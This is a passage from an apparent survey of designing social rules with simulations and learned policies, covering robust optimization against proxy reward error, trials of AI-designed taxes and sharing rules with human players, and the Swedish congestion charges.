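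The learned policies imposed stricter rules early and relaxed them sooner. In the simulation, they raised federal welfare by 4.7% over the historical policies, and welfare rose in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. The researchers then altered the model without retraining the policies. They made transmission up to 15% more or less responsive to restrictions, and unemployment up to 50% more or less responsive. The learned policies kept their advantage in most of these variants but could lose it when both responses changed a lot.

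This comparison favours the learned policies. They could react to the infections and job losses in each altered simulation, while the historical policies stayed fixed, even though real governors would have reacted too. The researchers also trained the learned policies on data from all of 2020 but applied them from March, when most of those data did not yet exist.

The test also varied only two numbers. In every variant, infections did not cross state lines, vaccinated people were fully immune, and a second lockdown worked as well as the first. Trott and colleagues discuss several of these simplifications, and note that people may tire of restrictions.

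The policies are simple enough for a reader to inspect, and they have another weakness. They shift strongly toward looser restrictions as time passes, even if infections and vaccinations stay the same. A rule that relaxes by the calendar may do well in a simulation where vaccines always arrive in January 2021 but badly if they arrive six months late. Changing the vaccine date in the simulation would probably reveal this weakness, but changing how strongly transmission responds to restrictions might not.

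Trott and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not endorse using its policies for actual policymaking. The test still has some value, because a policy that failed within 15% of its own calibration would be easy to reject.

### Preparing for the worst formula

A designer may be just as unsure of the formula for the value as of how people behave. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward formula that has a given correlation r with the proxy under a base policy. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these formulas. For any policy, the worst-case gain over the base policy is

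r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

where G is the gain in the proxy, in standard deviations, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used in their penalty. Any formula in the set has a part that agrees with the proxy and a part that is unrelated to it. The first term is the benefit from the part that agrees. The second is the most that the unrelated part could take away, and it is small if the policy raises the proxy without changing much else.

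The same algebra applies to choosing a norm system at random from the top tenth, where G is 1.75 and χ² is 9. If r is 0.5, the worst case is a loss of 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.7 under the bound that Laidlaw and colleagues proved. The newer formula therefore gives a more accurate figure for the possible loss, but it doesn't let an authority use a weaker proxy, because both formulas turn positive at the same correlation, 0.81.

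Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same five tasks as Laidlaw and colleagues. It achieved better worst-case rewards than the earlier penalty and broadly comparable true rewards. The worst-case advantage came partly from the fact that only the new method was trained for the worst case. Some also came from better training of the network that estimates how far a policy has moved from the base policy. When the researchers gave the earlier method the same extra training, its worst-case results improved too.

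A broader test used 1,000 random formulas at each level of correlation in the traffic and pandemic simulators. Over a wide range of correlations, the new policies' rewards were higher on average and varied less from one formula to another.

A second version of the method assumes that the true formula is a weighted sum of known features. It suits a designer who knows which outcomes matter but not how much each should count. This version did best when the worst case could involve only those features. When the true formula included a feature that training had left out, its results got worse, while those of the general version hardly changed.

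The correlation r is hard to know in practice. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. This method avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't measure how well the proxy tracks the goal.

The guarantee also fails in situations that the base policy never reaches. A formula can take any value there without affecting the correlation, so there is no limit to how bad the worst case can be. The researchers excluded histories that included such situations from their worst-case figures and separately reported how often policies entered them. If the base policy were a set of existing tax laws, a society under a 79% wealth tax would probably be such a situation.

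### Faults that every model shares

The main objection to all these methods is that they cannot correct a fault shared by every model. Suppose parking fines cause some poor households to lose their cars, a harm equal to 0.005 on the score's scale for every euro above 40. The three models of drivers measure only compliance, so none includes this harm. Once we subtract it, no fine scores higher than 40 euros in any model, yet the best-average rule selected 160 euros and the least-regret rule selected 80.

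The worst-case rule selected 40 euros only because the models disagree more as fines move further from the data. If the existing fine had caused the harm that everyone overlooked, the same rule would have kept that fine in place.

Defenders can reply that a single model would contain the shared fault too, plus its own faults. Suppose each model's error for a norm system has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.2. The total error has a standard deviation of 0.22 with one model, 0.12 for the average of ten, and 0.10 for the average of 100. Using several models is worthwhile, but after the first ten, more models of the same kind reduce the error very little.

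The designer would do better to make the models less alike, for instance by asking separate teams to build them or by including one with language-model agents. The 100 climate models came from a single research literature, so they probably share more assumptions than one would expect of 100 models.

It can also be unclear whether a model belongs in the set. Classical decision theory requires each model to be either in or out, but Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, allow its membership to be any number from 0 to 1. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1, so a council can take the backlash model more seriously without taking the others less seriously. If the backlash model has a membership of 0.5 and the other two have full membership, its regrets count half. The 160-euro fine's largest regret then falls from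 0.60 to 0.30, and it replaces the 80-euro fine as the least-regret choice.

Dominitz and Manski find that this weighting works with averages and regret but often goes wrong with the worst-case rule. For example, a model with zero membership contributes a score of zero. If all the other scores are positive, that zero becomes the worst case, although the model shouldn't count at all.

To allow for models that nobody has thought of, which degrees of membership don't help with, Dominitz and Manski add a residual state that stands for everything missing from the list. They propose bounding how bad its outcomes could be. Suppose the council accepts that, in the residual state, each euro above 40 might lower the score by up to k and would bring no benefit. The 80-euro fine could then have a regret of 40 × k there. The largest regret of the 40-euro fine is still 0.60, so the least-regret rule favours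 80 euros as long as k is below 0.015. Above that, it favours keeping the fine at 40.

No simulation can provide a value for k, because k concerns harms that none of the models include. Drivers who have struggled to pay a parking fine may have a better idea of how large k is than the modellers do.

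## Testing the selected norms on people

Before any authority adopts the selected norms, researchers can pay people to play a game under them and observe how they behave. Teams at Salesforce and Google DeepMind have run such trials since 2020 with rules they had first optimized on simulated people.

### The AI Economist's tax schedule

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested a tax schedule from the AI Economist, whose simulated agents learn to maximize their own utility, on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played a five-minute version of the agents' game, in which players gather materials and build houses. They played under four tax systems in random order: the learned schedule, the Saez taxes, a version of the US federal income tax, and no tax. Each participant earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, which increased with their after-tax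 coins and decreased with their labour.

The researchers had to change the game before people could play it. They removed trading because no interface they tried was usable enough. They also changed the rules so that moving and gathering required no labour, and increased the labour needed to build a house by 50%. People earned much less than the agents had, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three to keep every bracket in use.

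In simulation, the AI Economist beat the Saez taxes by 16% on the product of equality and productivity, but it set new rates every tax year. For the trial, the researchers picked one fixed schedule, called "Camelback" for its shape, from a set that had done at least as well as the other taxes. They mention that planners trained with more randomness transferred less well, which suggests that the researchers had seen some transfer results before choosing. If so, selection bias may explain part of Camelback's success with people.

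In 51 games with 58 participants, Camelback scored about as well as the Saez taxes on the product of equality and productivity. It scored higher than the federal schedule and no tax, but only its lead over no tax was statistically significant. In another 60 games with 51 participants, it scored higher than the other three on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with fewer coins.

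The taxes' relative performance was much the same as in simulation, but people often got less utility than the agents. Some participants blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the agents had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading partly explains this.

The analysis also excluded 14 of the 125 games because total productivity was below 1,000 coins. Lost connections and idle players probably account for many of these. But a tax that discourages work also lowers productivity, so this cutoff could remove games in which a tax schedule failed.

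### A rule chosen by vote

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used votes as the score. In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player always gets 10, and the other three all get the same amount, which is 10 or less. Players can keep their coins or put them into a shared fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among them.

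The learned rule was tested against three others. The first divides the fund equally. The second pays players in proportion to the number of coins they put in. The third pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they put in, so a player who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets as much as one who gives 10 out of 10.

The simulated players were neural networks that imitated people from earlier sessions, which had more than 4,000 participants. In the simulated elections, each player tended to vote for the rule that paid it more relative to its starting coins. The search produced a rule that pays players mostly by the fraction of their coins they put in, but gives almost nothing to those who put in less than about half.

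The researchers then recruited 2,508 people. They played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under one of the rival rules, then voted on which to play again. The table shows the percentage of votes for the learned rule, first in simulation and then among people.

| Coins for each of the other three players | Against equal shares | Against payment by number of coins | Against payment by fraction |
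|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.5 → 56.8 | 60.6 → 62.2 | 51.3 → 43.5 |
| 4 | 61.7 → 70.3 | 54.6 → 66.7 | 51.0 → 51.8 |
| 6 | 64.4 → 62.8 | 53.0 → 58.3 | 51.6 → 58.2 |
| 8 | 64.2 → 68.8 | 52.3 → 57.5 | 51.5 → 51.1 |
| 10 | 67.5 → 70.7 | 52.1 → 59.8 | 51.9 → 64.5 |

The simulation predicted that the learned rule would win in all fifteen cases, and the rule won in fourteen. The simulation also correctly predicted that, overall, equal shares would be the easiest rival to beat and payment by fraction the hardest.

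The simulation was much less accurate about how the vote depends on inequality. When the learned rule competed against payment by fraction, its predicted share of the vote varied by at most one percentage point across levels of inequality, while its real share varied by 21 points. In a very unequal society, the simulation predicted a narrow win for the learned rule, but the rule got only 43.5% of the vote. That loss might be due to chance, because four people who played together don't vote independently. When the researchers combined the two most unequal conditions, the learned rule got 47.4%, which they could not reliably distinguish from a tie.

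Koster and colleagues also measured how much the simulated players' behaviour matters. They repeated the search with players who adjust their contributions to raise their own earnings, and kept the voting model the same. When 736 people compared the two resulting rules, 57.2% preferred the one developed with simulated players that imitated people.

When players started with unequal amounts, the rule found using simulated selfish players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. This is unusually direct evidence of harm from behavioral misspecification, because the two searches differed only in the simulated behavior. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

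The learned rule also beat human designers. The researchers trained 61 former players for up to an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New participants preferred the learned rule to the human designers' choices 63.3% of the time. The designers tended to under-reward poorer players who contributed a large share of what they had.

### Simple rules that did as well

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a resource that people can use up. The resource is a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a planner offers shares of the pool to four players, who keep what they like and return the rest. The returned units grow by 40%, up to the maximum, but an empty pool never recovers. The score is the total that players keep over 40 rounds.

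The simulated players again imitated people. The data came from 537 games, including some that people had played under early versions of the planner (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the preprint of the study).

In the first trial, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four rules. Under equal shares, people kept too much, and only 5% of the pools lasted 40 rounds. When each player's share depended on what they had returned in the previous round, 60% of the pools lasted, but never with all four players still in the game, because anyone who returned nothing got no more offers. Under an even mix of these two rules, 30% of the pools lasted.

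Under the learned planner, 65% of the pools lasted, and more than half of those had all four players. If a player returned nothing, the planner typically withheld offers for one to five rounds and then made a generous one. Players kept about two and a half times as much in total as under proportional shares, and the Gini index was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The simulation had closely predicted the amounts kept, the inequality, the number of active players and the round in which pools ran out.

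The researchers then wrote a simple rule that mixes equal and proportional shares. The weight on equal shares is

(units in the pool / 200)²²

so a full pool gives everyone the same. The weight drops to 0.32 when the pool is 95% full and to 0.10 when it is 90% full. In a second trial, this rule did about as well as the planner on the total kept and had a lower Gini index. The simulation had predicted the similar totals, although its players had no data from people living under the simple rule.

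For a third trial, Koster and colleagues trained a new planner on more human data and compared it with the simple rule, testing each on 80 groups. The planner produced a higher total but more inequality. Participants judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and would rather play under it again.

This looks like mild overoptimization, because a more powerful search raised the score but produced a rule that people liked less. However, the researchers told participants how the simple rule worked but only what the planner's goal was, so some of the preference may come from the explanation.

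McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, also found that a simple copy of a learned planner worked as well as the original. Their planner recommends which members of a 16-person group should form or break links, rather than setting payments, and the members can refuse. In each of 15 rounds, a member can pay a small amount per neighbour to give every neighbour twice that amount. The simulated players followed formulas that the researchers had fitted to people's choices under rival planners.

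In a trial with 768 people, about 70% of choices were cooperative at the start. By the last round, cooperation was 77.7% under the learned planner, 61.2% under a rule that separates cooperators from others, 57.0% with random recommendations, and 42.8% when the links between participants never changed. The learned planner placed people who didn't cooperate in small neighbourhoods of people who did. A version that used only members' latest choices and the round number did equally well with 224 new participants.

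Under the learned planner, however, people who didn't cooperate earned more than those who did. Fifteen rounds may be too few for participants to notice this and act on it.

### Rankings and levels

A simulation can rank norm systems correctly even if it mispredicts how well each one will do. In these trials, the simulated rankings mostly matched the results with people. The predicted scores also matched in the common-pool game, but people earned less than the agents in the tax game, and many margins in the vote were far from the predictions.

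Levels are hard to predict when small differences in behaviour compound. *Deep mechanism design*, an overview of learned social and economic policies, notes that games about shared resources often have several equilibria, including one where everybody cooperates and one where the resource collapses. Suppose the planner in the common-pool game offers players the whole pool every round and they return a fraction c of it. The pool then multiplies by 1.4 × c each round, up to its limit of 200, so it stays full only if c is at least about 71%.

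If players return 72%, they keep 56 units a round and 2,240 in total. If they return 68%, the pool shrinks by nearly 5% a round, and they keep about 1,150 in total. Making the simulated players four percentage points too generous would therefore have almost doubled the predicted score.

A simulation only has to rank norms correctly to help a town choose between them, but the ranking must include the present rule. Suppose 75% of drivers obey the present parking rule, and a simulation predicts that 90% will obey under a new schedule of fines, when the true figure is 70%. If the town compares the simulated 90% with the recorded 75%, it will choose the wrong rule. To compare the rules fairly, it has to put the present one through the same simulation. The predicted values must also be accurate when a norm has to raise enough money to pay for its enforcement, or when there is a limit on how many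 people it may ruin.

A correct ranking of a few rules is fairly weak evidence. A simulation that ordered rules at random would be right half the time with two rules and one time in 24 with four. Rules that differ greatly, such as a learned planner and equal shares, are also easier to rank than the closely matched rules that a search has to choose between at the end. The votes on payment by fraction show how large the errors can be when two rules are similar.

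The DeepMind teams' simulated players learned from people who had played the same game under other rules, an advantage few governments have. In the common-pool and voting trials, some of those people had played under earlier versions of the learned rule. None of the trials used language-model agents as the simulated people, so they don't show whether rules tuned on such agents would transfer to real people.

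### What a short game leaves out

The participants were volunteers from online platforms who spent about half an hour on each experiment. In the common-pool game, each unit they kept was worth less than a penny. People may cooperate when only pennies are at stake and still resist a norm that threatens their home or business. They may also need years to learn how to avoid such a norm.

Koster and colleagues checked for short-term learning by having 80 groups play three common-pool games in a row. The total that players kept rose from the first game to the third under the new planner and fell under proportional shares. This is reassuring, but each group played fewer than a hundred rounds.

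Participants also had no way to organize. In the tax trial, Zheng and colleagues told them not to communicate, and the common-pool game gave players no means of doing so. Nobody could go on strike, campaign against the rule or hide income under someone else's name. People who disliked a rule could quit, but the common-pool researchers discarded the games in which somebody dropped out, about 10% of the total, which could have hidden a rule's tendency to drive people away.

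The groups were also small, with four players sharing one pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which each person is also a local pool and the exchanges between neighbours overlap. A town is more like this network than like a small group sharing one pool.

A trial that reproduces the simulator's game also can't reveal that the game is unrealistic. If researchers asked people to play the tax model, its common fund would still earn 5% at every step, and collecting taxes would still cost nothing. Participants would accept both as rules of the game, so the trial would test only the simulator's assumptions about how people behave.

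Testing norms on people with the same score used in the simulation also leaves proxy error hidden. A trial of the norms selected for fairness could confirm that evaders end up poor without recording what happened to everyone else. The vote and questionnaires in the DeepMind studies go further because they let participants judge the outcome. But a majority can vote for a rule that treats the minority badly, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge in the voting study.

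### A protocol for a trial

Suppose a designer plans to use groups of 20 people, four in each wealth segment, to test the tax norms selected for fairness. Before recruiting anyone, the designer should freeze the norms and publish a plan that gives the predicted score for every rule in the trial and the criteria for excluding games from the analysis. A game can be excluded for a problem such as a lost connection, but not for a low score.

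The plan should fix the number of groups too. People in the same group affect each other, so the group is the unit that counts. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rules with the usual 5% significance test, each rule needs about

16 × (standard deviation between groups / d)²

groups. If fairness scores vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.4 and the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.2, that means 64 groups, or 1,280 people, for each rule.

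The trial should compare the selected norms with at least two other rules. One is the current rule, to test whether the change is worth making. The other is a simple alternative, such as a flat tax with equal payments from the fund, to test whether the selected norms work well enough to justify their complexity. Participants should get equally clear explanations of all the rules, since otherwise the trial partly compares explanations.

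The designer should record outcomes that the search never optimized. For the fairness norms, these include how many people who always paid their taxes finished poorer than they began, and how poor the worst-off of them became. Participants should rate the rule at the end, and the report should separately show the ratings from those who did badly under it. The report should also state how many people quit.

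Everyone in the trial should be free to evade, because these norms give far more people a reason to evade than the few fixed evaders in the published model. In the two richest segments, which contain eight of the 20 participants, evading costs less on average than paying. If all eight evaded, only four of them could finish in the poorest segment, so the fairness score could not exceed 0.

Finally, the designer should pay some experienced participants to exploit the rule, and pay them more the more they gain. They should be able to talk to each other, pool their money and hold it under other people's names. Once they find a trick that works, the designer can explain it to a few members of each new group and run the comparison again. If the selected norms now do worse than the flat tax, their earlier lead depended on nobody knowing the trick.

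## Introducing the norms in a real society

The norm systems in the earlier sections have been tested only in simulations or in games with paid volunteers. Evidence about whole cities has to come from rules that planners designed with a simulation, or whose effects they forecast with one, without searching for the highest alignment score. Congestion charges in two Swedish cities are useful cases because researchers compared the forecasts with what drivers did.

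### Two congestion charges

In January 2006 Stockholm began a seven-month trial of a charge on cars entering or leaving the inner city. Each crossing cost 1 to 2 euros, depending on the time of day, with a daily maximum of 6 euros. Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013. There, a driver who crosses the ring of charging points several times within 60 minutes pays only once.

*The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) gives the target and result for Stockholm. *Forecasting effects of congestion charges* (West, Börjesson and Engelson, 2016) compares a forecast for Gothenburg with the outcome.

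| | Target or forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, fall in traffic across the ring (target) | 10–15% | about 22% |
| Gothenburg, fall in peak traffic across the ring | 11% | 12% |
| Gothenburg, average travel time saved on selected roads | 14.0% | 14.6% |
| Gothenburg, crossings that cost nothing under the hourly rule | about 30% | 45% |

The model matched the outcome in Gothenburg partly because it was fitted to it. West and colleagues used an updated model with the roads and land use of 2013, and adjusted how much its drivers would pay to save time to agree with the observed outcome. The model still underestimated the fall in traffic outside peak hours.

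*Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2013) concludes that Stockholm's traffic model was good enough to design the congestion charge and did considerably better than experts' unaided judgment. Its main failure was missing the large fall in queuing times, because a static model could not represent a queue that backs up and blocks the junction behind it. *The role of volume-delay functions in forecasting and evaluating congestion charging schemes* (2015) finds that the model therefore considerably understated the charge's economic benefits.

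Whether the model overstated or understated the fall in traffic is less clear. The 2015 paper finds that it overstated the fall. But *Stockholm charge has immediate positive impact*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that drivers responded more than predicted, which left projected income 20–30% below expectations.

The error about queues is worrying for norm synthesis because it made a good rule look worse than it was. A search that scored charges by simulated time savings might have rejected this one. Nobody would then have discovered the mistake, because authorities don't introduce norms that a search rejects.

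Neither city chose its charge by maximizing a score. Stockholm's target was loosely based on earlier proposals, and the city left a congested bypass free because neighbouring municipalities objected. Gothenburg's main aim was to raise 100 million euros a year, and its model wasn't agent-based but used formulas to divide trips among destinations, means of transport and routes. Because neither charge was selected from thousands of candidates, there was little room for selection bias to inflate the forecasts. The two cases suggest that simulation can forecast the effects of a moderate price change quite well, but they are weak evidence about the extreme norms that a search can select.

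### Tracing a failure to its cause

Suppose the small town from the first section introduces its schedule of fines. The search gave the schedule a score of 0.90. After a year, the same formula applied to the town's records gives 0.55, and the residents rate the fairness of the result at 0.35. The town can divide this shortfall by correcting one thing at a time:

| | Score | Drop | Likely cause of the drop |
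|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the search | 0.90 | | |
| Same norms, fresh random seeds | 0.88 | 0.02 | Lucky runs |
| Simulator given the drivers' observed behaviour | 0.68 | 0.20 | Wrong assumptions about behaviour |
| Simulator also given the year's fuel prices and population | 0.63 | 0.05 | Outside events |
| Formula applied to the real town | 0.55 | 0.08 | Artifacts, missing mechanisms or chance |
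| Residents' ratings | 0.35 | 0.20 | Proxy error |

The drop of 0.08 is the hardest to explain. A simulated score averages hundreds of histories, but the town's score comes from only one, which may have been unlucky. Results from more years or similar towns would show how much scores vary by chance, and changing the simulator's technical settings would show whether an artifact of the simulation contributed. The share of the total drop attributed to each correction also depends on the order in which the corrections are made, because drivers may respond differently to a fine when fuel is expensive.

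The effect of a norm is harder to isolate in a real society because several things change at once. Gothenburg improved its public transport two weeks before its congestion charge began, and West and colleagues could not separate the two effects. They relied on evidence from Stockholm, where Eliasson attributes at most 0.1 percentage points of the 22% fall in traffic to extra buses.

Outside events can also hide an effect that persists. In 2008, traffic across Stockholm's congestion charge ring was 18.1% below its 2005 level, compared with 21.0% during the trial, so the effect of the charge seemed to be fading. After adjustment for fuel prices, employment, car ownership, inflation and exemptions, the reduction was 20.7% in 2008 and 21.4% during the trial.

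Asking people how they responded may not help. When researchers compared Stockholm drivers' own accounts with traffic counts, they found that the drivers had apparently not noticed about three quarters of the fall in trips. Surveys can measure what people think of a norm, but the simulation requires records of what they did.

A model can also get the total right because its errors cancel out. In the Gothenburg model, 70% of crossings cost money, against 55% in reality, so the model overstated the average charge per crossing by roughly a quarter. Yet it predicted a slightly smaller fall in peak traffic than actually occurred, probably because its drivers responded too weakly to the charge. Correcting only one of these errors would have made the forecast worse.

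### Introducing a norm in stages

Stockholm's congestion charge trial was unusually useful as an experiment because the city switched the charge off. Traffic fell when the charge began, rose to 5–10% below its 2005 level after the charge ended on 31 July 2006, and fell again when it returned in August 2007. An unrelated trend is unlikely to have reversed on all three dates. Traffic may have stayed below its 2005 level while the charge was off because some drivers had formed new habits, though roadworks and faulty equipment make the 5–10% figure uncertain.

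A norm that people can't easily unlearn, like the day-care fine, gives a less clear result when it ends. The authority can instead introduce it in some districts before others and draw lots for the order. The estimated effect is

(change in districts with the norm) − (change in districts still waiting)

Suppose compliance with parking rules rises from 60% to 72% in the first five districts to adopt the norm, and from 60% to 63% in the districts that don't have it yet. The norm's effect is the difference between the two increases, or 9 percentage points. If the simulator predicted 20, the town discovers the overestimate before most of its residents live under the norm.

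The simplest way to update the prediction is a weighted average:

new prediction = (w × simulated effect + n × observed effect) / (w + n)

where n is the number of districts observed and w is the number of districts that the simulator's prediction counts for. With w = 10, the prediction drops from 20 points to 16.3 after five districts, and to 14.5 after five more with the same result. A designer with less trust in the simulator would choose a smaller w. The search can then run again with the updated simulator, ideally with a new prediction published before each stage.

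### Learning about norms that nobody has tried

If n is zero, the formula returns the simulator's prediction unchanged, so refitting each norm from its own results never corrects the prediction for a norm that is not in use. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, call this lock-in.

They study an operator, such as a retailer, who runs many similar units at once. A simulator fitted to past data recommends an action for each unit, but an unobserved variable, such as the level of demand, may have shifted since. The operator can respond in four ways:

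- keep following the original recommendation
- refit the simulator using results from the actions already in use
- explore, which means trying other actions on any unit at any time
- experiment, which means assigning other actions at random to a chosen sample for a fixed period

It can be proved that no strategy beats the original recommendation if nothing has changed. But if an untried action steadily improves and results from the action in use don't reveal it, the loss can grow with the square of time, however often the operator refits the model. Suppose, for example, that warning letters would outscore a town's fine by 0.01 in the first month, 0.02 in the second, and so on. Keeping the fine would then lose a total of 0.55 after ten months and 2.10 after twenty.

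Finding such a change requires trying an action that looks worse. Let p be the least that one such trial costs if nothing has changed. Any test with a false-alarm rate α and a chance β of missing a real change then has an expected cost of at least

p × (1 − α − β)

With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, that is 0.75 × p. Parikh and colleagues therefore limit the loss that the simulator predicts from trying other actions. The real loss can exceed this limit by an amount that depends on the simulator's errors.

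The strategies were tested on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days, where the decision was how much stock to order. When mistakes were cheap, extra data raised profits by about 3% at most. Refitting worked best when mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at only a few machines.

Experiments did best in most of the cases where mistakes caused large losses and many machines had changed. When existing data did not show the shift at the machines where it began, the median gain over the original recommendation was 72% for experiments, 51% for refitting, and 50% and 35% for the two exploring strategies.

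When nothing had changed, experiments cost about 2% of profits in most cases, close to what the simulator had predicted. The two exploring strategies lost 16–30% and 87–96%, respectively. The simulator helped in deciding whether to test and estimating what a test would cost, but choosing among the candidate tests at random worked as well as ranking them by simulated gain.

No real machines took part, and several assumptions fit machines better than people. One assumption is that an action at one unit doesn't affect another. Suppose a town introduces a parking fine in one of two similar districts. A hundred illegally parked cars leave, but 40 of them park illegally in the other district. The comparison shows a difference of 140 cars, although the town has only 60 fewer illegally parked cars. Introducing the fine across whole towns, or leaving a buffer between districts, reduces this error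 but provides fewer units to compare.

Parikh and colleagues also assume that the simulator matched the past exactly, that all units follow the same underlying rules, and that the hidden variable changes only gradually. Drivers may differ in ways the model leaves out, and a court ruling or a scandal can change their behaviour suddenly.

### Tuning the simulator to give better advice

The simulator that predicts best may not lead to the best action, although researchers usually fit simulators to predict well. In *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) instead adjust the simulator according to how well the policy it produces performs in reality. An inner loop finds the best policy in the current simulator. An outer loop tries that policy in the real system and changes the simulator's parameters in the direction that should improve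 the real result.

For a small example, let x be the size of a fine. The simulator predicts a benefit of θx − x², where θ is an adjustable parameter, while the true benefit is 4x − 2x². The simulator recommends x = θ/2. At θ = 4, which matches the true first coefficient, it recommends x = 2, where the true benefit is 0. The outer loop multiplies two slopes:

(change in x per unit of θ) × (change in true benefit per unit of x) = 0.5 × (−4) = −2

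The result is negative, so θ falls. It settles at θ = 2, where the simulator recommends the best fine, x = 1. But the simulator now predicts a benefit of 1 when the true benefit is 2, so the authority shouldn't use this forecast to plan a budget.

Anand and colleagues tried the method on two small mathematical problems and a simulated drone. The drone's "real world" was a second copy of the same simulator with different settings. The method closed the performance gap, and the drone's estimated mass settled at a wrong value that still produced good control. Training the policy directly in the "real" copy also reduced the gap. When several settings give equally good policies, the researchers suggest choosing the one that predicts best.

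Each outer step requires results from the real system, so people must live under another provisional rule each time. The method also maximizes the measured reward. If that reward is a poor proxy, removing simulator error could make the outcome worse, because the search would exploit the proxy more effectively in the real society.

A simulator can also help to plan informative trials. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, trained a robot in simulation to explore, then used the real data it collected to learn to push a puck. This succeeded in six of six real trials, while a policy transferred directly from the simulator failed in all six. Random choice worked for the vending-machine tests, which came from a short list, but a robot moving at random may never touch the puck. Norm trials are more like the vending-machine tests, since an authority can usually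 list the few rules it is willing to try.

### When people learn the measure

After a norm takes effect, people find out what it rewards. Stockholm exempted cars that could run on alternative fuels from its congestion charge, to encourage less polluting vehicles. Between 2006 and 2009, their share of cars rose from 3% to 15%. Other incentives contributed, but Eliasson cites several studies that found the exemption important.

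The exemption depended on what a car *could* burn, so someone who bought an ethanol car and filled it with petrol still drove free. It succeeded in creating a market for ethanol cars but was much weaker as a proxy for clean air, and critics came to question whether the cars helped the environment at all. The city ended the exemption for newly sold cars in 2009 and for all cars in 2012.

People can adapt to a rule without acting in bad faith. Much of the unpredicted free driving in Gothenburg came from people who crossed the ring and returned within an hour, a kind of trip the model left out. Many of these drivers may just have had short errands, and the effect on revenue is the same whether or not they planned their trips around the rule.

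The norm also changes the data available for the next search. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017) found in *The Swedish Congestion Charges* that traffic in both Stockholm and Gothenburg responded less strongly to later increases than to the original charge. A likely reason is that the original charge had already removed the drivers who were easiest to deter. A simulator fitted to data from the original charge would therefore overstate the benefit of raising it, and a search using that simulator would tend to set the charge too high.

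Enforcement records can also mislead because they depend on where inspectors are sent. Suppose two districts of a town have the same rate of illegal parking, but the town sends 60% of its inspectors to the first. That district will produce about 60% of the recorded offences. If the town then assigns inspectors in proportion to the records, it will send about 60% there again every year, and the records will always seem to justify the choice. Sending a few inspectors to streets chosen at random would reveal the equal rates.

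### Limits to set before the norm takes effect

The authority should measure outcomes that the score omits, starting before the norm takes effect. Stockholm's evaluation produced almost 30 reports on subjects that included emissions, road safety, taxis and public transport. They found no measurable harm to shops, which many people had feared, and no severe increase in traffic on roads around the city. Both effects would have been harder to check for without figures from before the charge.

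The authority should also decide in advance which results will suspend the norm, such as a rise of more than five percentage points in the share of households that fall behind on rent. The more often it checks, the stronger the evidence each check should require. If a harmless norm has a 5% chance of failing each monthly check by luck, and the checks are independent, it has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. Lowering the chance per check to about 0.4% brings the yearly chance down to about 5%.

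An expiry date makes the authority decide again once it has evidence. Support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose from 34% just before the trial to 53% during it. In the referendum that followed, 53% voted to keep the charge, and by late 2013 support had reached 72%. Eliasson thinks support rose partly because the benefits were larger than expected and the drawbacks smaller than people had feared.

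But he also mentions that people generally tend to prefer what they are used to. Approval rose even among people who did not own a car. A survey taken after adoption therefore reflects both the norm's effects and people's familiarity with it, and an authority that reports only the later figure may take people's resignation to the norm as evidence that it succeeded.

Money is no simpler as a measure of value. People who agree about the traffic can still disagree about how good the outcome is. In *The Stockholm Toll*, Prud'homme and Kopp (2006) estimated yearly gains of 110 million kronor from saved time and 102 million from a better environment, against a loss of 66 million to drivers who stopped using the road because of the charge. They called the time savings modest and counted the cost of running the system as a major expense. Eliasson, by contrast, describes the fall in congestion as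 dramatic.

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. Honest taxpayers who ended up poor under the tax norms selected for fairness could have complained after the first payment, while the fairness score was still rising. The complaints office needs the power to suspend a penalty and should answer to someone other than the norms' designers. It should also look for people who are unlikely to complain.

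### Consent and authority

Some people object that an authority has no right to use its citizens as experimental subjects, because residents can't opt out of a tax the way a paid participant can leave a trial. Defenders reply that introducing an untested norm everywhere is also an experiment, but one that is harder to learn from. That reply is persuasive when the authority already intends the norm for everyone and uses a lottery only to decide which districts go first.

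The case for testing a norm on a real society is much weaker when the authority expects the norm to be worse and assigns it only to learn from the result. In Parikh and colleagues' analysis, most of the benefit of a test can go to units that took no part in it. This does no harm when the units are vending machines, but if a town charges one neighbourhood a higher fine so that others can have a better rule, the people who pay it have a strong claim to be asked first and compensated.

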